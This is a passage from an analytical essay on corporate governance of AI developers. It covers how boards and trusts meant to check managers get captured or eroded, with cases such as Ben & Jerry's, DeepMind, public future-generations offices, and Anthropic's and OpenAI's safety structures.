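A guardian body is captured when it comes to serve those it is meant to check. A captured committee could halt a release but no longer wants to, for reasons unrelated to the evidence, such as loyalty to the chief executive who chose its members. Erosion is the gradual loss of a guardian body's powers, resources or mandate. An eroded committee may be unable to halt a release even if it wants to, perhaps because it has lost the only staff who could interpret the test results. Capture and erosion can lead to each other, since captured members rarely fight to keep their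 powers and a powerless body attracts few stubborn people.

Agreement between guardians and managers doesn't prove capture, because the managers may be right. Suppose one release in twenty should be halted. An honest and competent committee would still have about a 36% chance of approving twenty releases in a row.

A lawful change of mandate can also look like erosion. If a legislature took the power to approve releases away from a company's trust and gave it to a capable regulator, the absent parties might be no worse off, even though the trust would be weaker. But legality is weak evidence that a change is harmless, because most ways of weakening a guardian body are legal.

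| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Honest agreement | Outside experts who see the same evidence reach the same decisions, including when a halt would be expensive |
| Capture | The guardian body halts only releases that are cheap to delay, or relaxes its standards before a major launch |
| Erosion | Seats stay empty, requests for staff or information go unanswered, and fewer decisions reach the guardian body |
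| Lawful change of mandate | Someone independent of the managers openly agreed to the change, and another body took over the lost protection |

Most of this evidence is private. OpenAI's safety committee has requested two delays, for example, but outsiders cannot tell whether either was expensive.

### Appointments and co-opted boards

Influence over appointments is the easiest mechanism to measure. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, count directors as co-opted if they joined the board after the chief executive took office. They assume that the chief executive helped choose these directors, who therefore feel some allegiance. In a sample of large and medium-sized American companies from 1996 to 2010, 69% of directors were formally independent on average, but 47% were co-opted.

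Boards are normally more likely to dismiss a chief executive after the company's shares do badly. This link was almost two-thirds weaker on boards where 79% of directors were co-opted than on boards with the average 47%, and it nearly vanished when every director was co-opted. The same increase in co-option went with 7% higher pay for the chief executive, or about $345,000 a year, and the extra pay was no more closely tied to results.

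Formal independence explained little of this. Supervision tended to be weak where independent directors had joined after the chief executive, and stronger where they had joined before.

Successful chief executives may deserve higher pay, and they also tend to stay longer, so more directors join during their tenure. Coles and colleagues therefore adjusted for performance and length of service. They also used a 2002 change in stock-exchange rules that forced some companies to add independent directors. The new directors were co-opted by definition, so a reform meant to make boards more independent also made them more co-opted. The results mostly held up. The figures on dismissal are less certain than those on pay, because the researchers could not observe who had been fired and counted any departure before age 60 as a dismissal.

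*The bright side of co‐opted boards* presents evidence that co-option promotes innovation, because managers worry less about losing their jobs if a risky project fails. That may be good for shareholders, but a guardian body exists partly to stop managers from taking risks with other people's lives.

The measure is of little use at a company whose founder still runs it, because nearly every director will have joined after the chief executive. A better test in that case is who chose each guardian and who can decline to reappoint them.

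### Information, money and personal ties

Managers can influence guardians they did not choose. They might deliver a 900-page safety report the night before a decision, or commission only the tests a model is likely to pass. Guardians who see only reassuring evidence will approve a release in good faith, and may not realize that managers influenced their decision.

Dependence on managers for money and staff can weaken a guardian body without any threat being made. If managers set a committee's budget every spring, its members may avoid a fight with them in February. Relying on borrowed employees, as OpenAI's Foundation may have to, creates a similar dependence.

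Personal ties are harder to regulate. Guardians and managers in a small field may have studied together and hope to work together later. Dismissing a friend is painful, and members of OpenAI's overlapping boards might face the awkward task of dismissing a fellow director. But people tell their friends bad news sooner, so a guardian body made up entirely of strangers to the managers could learn less.

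Managers can narrow a mandate without amending its text. A committee responsible for "product safety" would lose much of its work if managers decided that a model's behaviour during testing was an engineering matter. They could also divide a large decision into small ones that each fall below the threshold for review.

Amendment and abolition are more visible, but the threat alone can make guardians cautious, as the dissolution clause may do at Anthropic.

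### Ben & Jerry's

Several of these mechanisms appear in the long dispute over the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Its founders, Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, sold it to Unilever in 2000 for $326 million, according to Magic Baltimore's *Ben & Jerry's sold for $326 million with 1 condition*. The sale was conditional on an independent board protecting the brand's social mission while Unilever ran the business. This division invited disagreement because deciding where to sell ice cream can be both a commercial and a moral choice.

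The relationship broke down in 2021, when Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. A 2022 settlement resolved a dispute over the sale of the brand's rights in Israel, but the independent board and Unilever have been back in court since 2024. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that the board accused Unilever of censoring statements about Gaza and President Trump, forcing out a sympathetic chief executive and withholding $4.5 million due under the settlement. Unilever denied the censorship and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

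In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business, Magnum, and kept 19.9% of it. Magnum introduced a code of conduct and a nine-year term limit that counted years already served. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026), the limit removed three Ben & Jerry's directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. By late January six of the eight directors had left, and the remaining two had links to Magnum and Unilever. The plaintiffs call this a purge, while Unilever calls it a lawful application of governance rules (BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase*, 2026).

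The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity funded by the company, asked to join the lawsuit in December 2025 after approved payments stopped, according to McQuiston's (2026) *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*. Magnum said it was committed to continuing to fund the Foundation, according to Marrow's *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. But in August 2026, Ben & Jerry's signalled that it intended to replace the Foundation.

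Magnum has a serious case for reform. It says its changes follow the merger agreement and are standard corporate governance. Mittal had been on the board since 2008, and Britain's corporate governance code lists more than nine years' service as something that can weaken a director's independence. Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports that Magnum also accuses Mittal of abusive behaviour, of appointing friends to the board over independent candidates, and of channelling about $350,000 from the Foundation to a nonprofit she founded.

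Mittal's lawyer says that Unilever's own executives had dismissed allegations now in the filing as slander, and that Magnum is trying to intimidate Mittal because she supports Palestinian rights. Mittal had already sued Unilever for defamation in March (Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry’s Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation*, 2026). The allegations in the filing remain unproven. If they are true, the board served its own members, which is a different fault from capture or erosion.

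An owner could legitimately want to correct such a fault. But Magnum applied the limit retroactively, which removed directors who were then opposing it in court. It could have counted only future years of service and asked an independent party to investigate the chair.

On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. He ruled that the merger agreement's "plain meaning" gave neither the independent directors nor the Foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, including over the appointment and removal of directors. The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules, so the ruling did not settle whether the term limit was lawful. They can also sue in their own names over the missed payments.

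Five days later, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors with experience in fields such as civil rights and environmental justice (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission*). Cohen argues that the company added them improperly. A spokesperson said the appointments gave it "the right governance as per the merger agreement" (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). Reuters' *Les fondateurs de Ben & Jerry's envisageraient une opération* reports that by late October the founders were exploring a plan to separate the brand from Magnum and give employees shares, but Magnum replied that the brand was not for sale.

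The old board was worn down, whatever Magnum's motives, because it lost its independent members and found that it could not sue on the company's behalf. It was clearly not captured, since it was still fighting its owner when those members left. It is too early to tell whether the new directors are captured. A good test would be whether they insisted on a public statement that was likely to reduce Magnum's sales.

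### DeepMind's attempt to gain independence

Ben & Jerry's founders obtained their protections as part of the sale, but the founders of DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, sought much of theirs afterwards. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had negotiated for years for a more independent legal structure and had considered one used by nonprofits. They argued that a single company should not control powerful AI. Google ended the talks without agreeing.

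Google had reasons to refuse. It had bought DeepMind and covered losses of hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and a protected structure might have limited Google's use of the research. DeepMind's founders could have refused to sell in 2014, but by 2021 they had little to bargain with except the threat to leave. The protected structure never came into existence, so this was neither capture nor erosion. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with another of its AI research groups.

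### Public offices in Israel, Hungary and Wales

Governments have weakened guardian bodies in similar ways. Rose's survey of public proxies for future generations includes three offices with quite different fates.

| Office | Notable powers | Legal basis | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's Commissioner for Future Generations, from 2001 | Could delay legislation | Ordinary law | Nobody filled the vacant post, although the law remained in force |
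| Hungary's Ombudsman for Future Generations, from 2008 | Could go to court | Constitution | A deputy commissioner replaced the ombudsman in 2012 |
| Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, from 2016 | Advises and monitors public bodies | Ordinary law | Still operating |

Israel's parliament ended the commissioner's work without repealing anything. In Hungary, the new deputy also has a basis in the constitution, but must go through a superior, the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, to reach the government. Constitutional status did not protect the ombudsman's rank, because the governing coalition had enough votes to adopt a new constitution. A supermajority requirement gives a guardian body little protection from opponents who already have a supermajority.

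The Welsh commissioner has no veto and no right to go to court. Ministers appointed the first one for a single seven-year term, so she could not seek reappointment. The office also replaced a weaker one, which shows that governments sometimes strengthen a proxy.

Rose suggests that politicians may see strong guardians as rivals and weak ones as unnecessary. The two strongest and the four weakest of his 25 proxies have all closed. But if the nine closures were random, there would still be a 12% chance that they included both of the strongest. Wales is also only one case, and its office is younger than the average survivor. At most, one can say that moderate powers and a broad base of supporters seem to help an office last.

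Survival is an incomplete measure of a guardian office's success, because an office that blocks a single disastrous law and then closes could do far more for future people than one that lasts for decades without obstructing anyone.

### Safeguards and their costs

The dispute at Ben & Jerry's suggests that a company should set term limits when it creates a guardian body and apply any later change only to new members. The drawback is that members who do the job badly may stay for years unless a court can remove them for misconduct.

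Vacant guardian seats need a deadline for being filled. If a seat stays empty for more than 60 days, an outside organisation named in the founding document could fill it, though that organisation may know little about the company and choose badly. A stricter rule would forbid the riskiest releases until the seat was filled, but guardians could then resign just to block a launch.

A company should let outsiders choose some of its guardians. It should also stagger the guardians' terms so that a new chief executive always faces some who were appointed earlier. However, long-serving guardians may defend an old strategy after the facts have changed.

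An endowment prevents managers from cutting off a guardian body's funding, but it also removes an easy way to stop waste, so an independent auditor would have to check the spending.

The founding document should let the guardian body sue in its own name over its membership, budget and powers. Lawsuits are slow and expensive, and they may expose secrets that would help an attacker. But limiting the right to those three subjects would at least keep ordinary business disputes out of court.

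To detect capture, outside experts could re-examine a random sample of the guardian body's decisions using the original evidence. They would need direct access to test results and employees, which would increase the risk of leaks. Managers might also put less in writing if they knew that outsiders would read it.

Changes to the guardian body's powers should require the consent of someone independent of both managers and investors. This requirement makes mistakes in the original design harder to correct, which is why Anthropic wanted a failsafe for its Trust. A company that insisted on a failsafe could delay any reduction in powers until a year after it published the reasons. Owners could still correct a bad design, but they could not weaken the guardian body in the middle of a dispute over a launch. However, a guardian body with a badly flawed mandate would also keep its powers for another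 year.

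## Whether proxies can outweigh investors

A guardian body with secure powers still has to use them against people who stand to lose a great deal of money. For a proxy to make a company give up profit and so reduce catastrophic risk, five conditions have to hold:

1. The proxy has the formal power to stop or change the decision.
2. It learns of the danger in time.
3. It is willing to act.
4. It can make its decision last.
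5. The decision lowers the total risk, including the risk from other companies.

The proxy can outweigh investors only if all five conditions hold. If each had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold only about a third of the time. The conditions probably aren't independent, though. For example, a proxy that expects investors to reverse its decision will be less willing to make it.

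### Power and information

The strongest objection about formal power is that most guardian bodies choose directors, while managers decide what to build and release. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*).

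A company can answer the objection by giving guardians power over particular decisions, as OpenAI did with its Safety and Security Committee. Anthropic has done this in one situation. When its case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that it adds little to the risk other developers already create, both the board and the Trust must approve the report that assesses the risk. The trustees can refuse without replacing any directors, so they have more power here than their right to elect directors suggests. But Anthropic rewrote this policy in February 2026 and could presumably do so again.

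The trustees can also sue to enforce the trust agreement. That will be much harder for outside shareholders, who Sharma reports must have held 10% of the relevant votes for at least a year and must keep them throughout the lawsuit. Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). A tenth of the company would cost $175 billion, although the threshold is lower because non-voting shares don't count.

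Even a powerful proxy may hear of a danger too late. Managers control most of the information, and they sometimes miss the danger themselves, as OpenAI's staff did before the attack on Hugging Face. The time available is also shrinking. NPR reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic's AI capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because its researchers now use AI tools. If so, when a warning takes a month to reach the trustees, the AI advances about as much in that time as it used to in two months. A company can shorten the delay by sending every failed test to the guardians automatically, so that nobody has to recognise its importance first, but somebody still has to run the right tests.

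### Whether a proxy will act

A proxy may do nothing even when it has power and a timely warning. Gadinis (2026) writes in slides for a class on AI companies that a company's legal form "widens the freedom to choose" but "never guarantees the choice".

The best evidence for this worry comes from company sales. Many American states have constituency statutes, which let directors consider employees, customers and other groups when they sell a company. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, 2020) examined 105 sales of public companies from 18 states with such laws to private equity firms between 2000 and 2019. Private equity buyers have strong financial reasons to cut costs, so directors who cared about employees had good reason to ask for protections for them.

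Corporate leaders rarely negotiated protections for employees or other stakeholders when selling their companies. In 95% of the sales, they negotiated no limit on the buyer's freedom to fire people, and in the few sales with a limit, employees had no power to enforce it. Customers, suppliers, creditors and the environment generally got no protection either, though a few deals included vague promises to keep a headquarters in place or continue local donations. The published study, *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2022), calls the rare protections mostly "cosmetic and practically inconsequential". Shareholders received a premium over the market price, and the companies' leaders often secured extra payments and jobs with the buyer.

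Bebchuk and colleagues considered whether directors had not asked the buyer for protections because they were unsure what the law allowed, felt bound to put shareholders first, or feared that shareholders would reject the deal. They found these explanations unlikely and concluded that directors had no incentive to ask, because a protection that cost the buyer money might have lowered the price and the directors' own gains. But a sale is an unusual decision because many directors leave afterwards. They might treat employees better if they had to go on working with them.

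The study's finding applies only partly to guardian bodies with a binding mandate. Constituency statutes allow directors to protect people other than shareholders, while OpenAI's mission-only rule requires its directors to put the mission first on safety matters. Anthropic's trustees own no shares, so they lack the incentive that the researchers blame. The finding applies much better to the ordinary directors of a public benefit corporation, who may own shares and have wide discretion.

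The people whom OpenAI's rule protects cannot enforce it, just as employees could not enforce the buyers' promises. A trustee who neither loses nor gains from a delay has no personal stake in requesting one, so much depends on the trustee's character. OpenAI's safety committee has requested two delays, so some guardians do act, at least when managers don't resist.

### How investors influence a company without votes

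OpenAI's directors used their power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but their decision lasted five days. Investors did not need votes to defeat it, because they can also influence a company through the money it hopes to raise, the contracts it has signed, its share price and the wealth of its staff.

A developer that will need more money has to consider what future investors might think. After Altman's return, Roberto Tallarita wrote that for this reason "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive" (quoted in Fried and Reiter, 2026, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*). His Harvard colleague Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 settlement if its structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable price.

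Anthropic's position is stronger. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the stock because the company is a public benefit corporation, but Anthropic could accept a modest discount. To raise $50 billion at a valuation of $1.75 trillion, it would have to sell about 2.9% of itself. At a valuation 10% lower, it would have to sell about 3.2%.

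Anthropic also held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, thezvi notes, and the listing brought in about $79 billion more, according to Hindustan Times. Revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, so losing a full quarter's revenue would use up less than a tenth of this money. The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO* calls the company unprofitable and describes a "voracious need for cash", but thezvi considers it profitable because most of its reported loss came from accounting charges.

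However, Anthropic has promised much of its cash to suppliers. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports agreements to buy $475 billion of computing capacity over the next decade, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel. thezvi puts its total commitments at roughly $800 billion. Spread evenly, the lower figure is about $12 billion a quarter, whether or not Anthropic releases anything. The largest suppliers, Google and Amazon, are also investors. They have no ordinary votes, but Anthropic would need their computers during any dispute. Two customers provide about a fifth of its revenue, and they might switch to a competitor if a promised model were late.

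Sharma recommends that, before approving a launch, boards ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay. This is good advice, because a proxy who already knows what the company can afford will be harder for managers to frighten with talk of ruin.

Shareholders can measure their losses by the share price. NPR reports that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a stake worth more than $20 billion, and that its 5,300 employees together hold an estimated $232 billion. If a delay cut the company's value by 10%, a co-founder with $20 billion would lose $2 billion and the employees would lose about $23 billion, while the trustees would lose nothing.

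The average employee would lose about $4.4 million, or perhaps $1.7 million if the $232 billion includes the founders' stakes. The trustees are good judges of a delay because they are indifferent to the share price, but they would be asking thousands of colleagues to lose money when they would lose none themselves. A founder would still have $18 billion, so the resentment might be greatest among employees who had planned to sell.

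Tallarita told NPR that if Anthropic's safety decisions hurt its profits, "the stock price will react" and investors will have reasons to press the company. Founders and employees would also have a reason to unite against the trustees if the share price fell.

The share price may not fall. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its delay in November 2026, although index funds were buying them at the time. A listing can also make staff less dependent on a particular chief executive, because they no longer have to wait for a single share sale, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023.

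### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to abandon social commitments over time. In their model, a bidder offers to buy a company and raise its profits by, say, polluting more. Many shareholders dislike pollution, but they sell because each owns too few shares to affect the outcome and so feels little responsibility for it. Directors who want to keep control expect this and start polluting before any bidder appears.

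*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, applies this idea to OpenAI and Anthropic but blames different people. Both companies shielded their boards from shareholders but gave large stakes in future profits to employees and technology suppliers, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders". These groups want profit as much as shareholders do, and they can also cripple the company by withdrawing their labour or computing power.

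The listing has strengthened this version of the argument as it applies to Anthropic, because its employees' shares are now worth so much. It has strengthened the original version less, because nobody can take over the company against the founders' wishes while they stay united and hold 50.1% of the general vote. But the chapter relies heavily on one crisis, OpenAI's in 2023, and its explanation of that crisis is openly speculative. At least one employee who signed the letter supporting Altman did so out of concern for safety.

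Anthropic's record is mixed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays an exchange in which Amodei lists costly choices the company has made, such as delaying Mythos, filtering biological content very aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. His critic Nathan Calvin lists, among other things, huge computing deals and the abandoned promise to pause. thezvi accepts that Amodei's choices were expensive but thinks other considerations compelled several of them. A company that cared only about profit would probably not have made all of these choices. But managers seem to have made them willingly, so they are weak evidence that a proxy could impose such choices on managers who objected.

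One remedy in the chapter is to give employees more shares when the company meets safety targets. Whoever measured safety would control everyone's pay, so the chapter proposes an outside referee similar to Anthropic's Trust. Harm might also appear long after a three-year award had paid out. Another remedy is a bond that the company need not repay if it keeps its social promises. Start-ups struggle to find lenders who will accept those terms, but a listed company could offer such bonds to the public.

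### Founders and investors as alternatives to a proxy

If employees and suppliers cause the drift, founders might protect the mission better than trustees can. Founders understand the technology, employees tend to follow them, and Anthropic's founders cannot lose a general vote as long as they agree with each other. Hart and Zingales list shares with extra votes as one way to prevent drift. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times. This promise is more credible because ordinary shareholders who object to it cannot outvote the founders.

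They cannot make the founders keep it either. A Los Angeles Times columnist objects that shareholders must have faith that the seven founders will always do the right thing. Everyone else must have the same faith. The case for founder control depends on the seven staying cautious as caution becomes more expensive for them personally. A proxy without shares is useful because the founders might not stay cautious.

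Fried and Reiter worry more about the proxies. Critics usually fear that guardians will do too little, but Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much, because they answer to nobody. In the worst case, which they call "double trouble", guardians both harm investors and defeat their own mission. When the board of Ben & Jerry's tried to end sales in the occupied West Bank, Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the fight that followed. Unilever then gave the Israeli licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. At OpenAI, most of the directors who dismissed Altman lost their seats, and some of the most safety-minded researchers later left to start potential competitors.

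Fried and Reiter argue that a "kill switch", which lets a large majority of investors remove the guardians, reduces this risk. They accept that it also makes guardians more likely to do too little. They wrote before Anthropic's prospectus appeared, and it now seems that the company's investors cannot use the switch unless all seven founders agree.

Fried and Reiter acknowledge that two failures are a small sample, and Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. They are still right that guardians can be incompetent and that someone should be able to remove them. Investors are a poor choice for that role, because they would see what a delay cost but not whether it had prevented a disaster.

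Investors and their children would die in a catastrophe too, so perhaps nobody needs to overrule them, but this depends on how much they own. Suppose a year's delay reduces the chance of extinction by 0.02 percentage points, as in the earlier example, and cuts the company's value by 10%. The extra safety is worth $2,000 to an investor who values her own life at $10 million. If she owns $5,000 of shares, she loses $500 and should favour the delay. With $1 million of shares, she loses $100,000 and should oppose it unless she cares about other people.

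The break-even holding is $20,000, so most small investors would gain from the delay, while nearly everyone with real influence over the company would lose. Small investors have too few votes to change the outcome, so they have little reason to try, much like the shareholders in Hart and Zingales's model. Market prices don't help either. thezvi points out that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds perform identically, so an investor choosing between them can ignore that possibility.

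### When a pause hands the lead to a rival

A proxy can win inside the company without making anyone safer. Fried and Reiter expect "unguarded" companies to rush to take the opportunities a guarded company gives up. According to NPR, Altman called the rivalry between developers a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and said it was a bad thing.

The invented figures below give the chance that each of two companies causes a catastrophe with its next model. The combined figure is the sum of the two, which is accurate enough when both are small.

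| What happens | Cautious company | Rival | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither company waits | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| The cautious company waits, and the rival carries on as planned | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| The cautious company waits, and the rival takes the lead and cuts its testing | 0.6% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| Both wait | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

Waiting lowers the cautious company's own risk by 0.4 percentage points, so it helps unless the rival's risk rises by more than that. Whether it does depends on how far behind and how careful the rival is, and on what the cautious company does with the time. According to the Los Angeles Times, Amodei told CNBC that Anthropic could drive at 200 miles an hour but might choose 90 and use the surplus for safety. That makes sense for a company with a surplus, but a company that is only just ahead has little surplus to use.

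Anthropic claims in its prospectus, as thezvi reads it, that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. A proxy who believes this will see danger in almost any long delay. But every developer can make the same argument, and if every proxy accepts it, no developer will delay. The Trust's power to approve a risk report that relies heavily on what other developers are doing therefore matters, because it lets people who own no shares judge the argument that shareholders find most tempting. To judge it well, though, they need to know how careful the rivals are, and Anthropic may not know that itself.

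The competition problem is a weaker objection to measures that cause little delay. A company can monitor every test and protect its model weights without losing much of its lead. The objection is strongest against a long halt by one company, which is also the measure that costs investors the most.

### Outside evaluators and coordinated pacing

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The Los Angeles Times reported that Amodei responded with an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, coordination between companies and countries, and independent evaluators inside Anthropic and other developers.

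Evaluators would mainly help proxies learn of dangers in time. METR's finding about the speed of Anthropic's progress, which became public in the month of the listing, was not reassuring. According to thezvi, METR also questioned the methods behind an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low. A trustee without technical training could put those questions to managers. An evaluator who finds a danger cannot stop the work, so the findings should go directly to whoever can. Evaluators could also confirm that a promised delay was real, which outsiders could not do when Anthropic postponed its training.

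Coordinated pacing deals with the competition problem itself. If all the leading developers wait, none of them takes the lead, as in the last row of the table. Investors also lose less, because customers cannot switch to a competitor with a better new model. But a developer that secretly breaks the agreement gains most when the others keep it, so coordination needs evaluators that every developer trusts. Competition law may also restrict agreements between rivals about their products, and developers in countries outside the agreement could catch up.

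thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. It later postponed training by about six weeks without waiting for anyone, so it is evidently willing to go a little further than that. A delay of six months would be a much harder test.

Proxies could make such an agreement last. Managers who sign it may later want to leave when a rival seems to be catching up, and their investors may encourage them. If leaving required the consent of Anthropic's Trust or OpenAI's safety committee, managers would first have to persuade people whose duty is to the mission. Developers without a guardian body would need a regulator or a contract with their competitors to bind them to the same promise.
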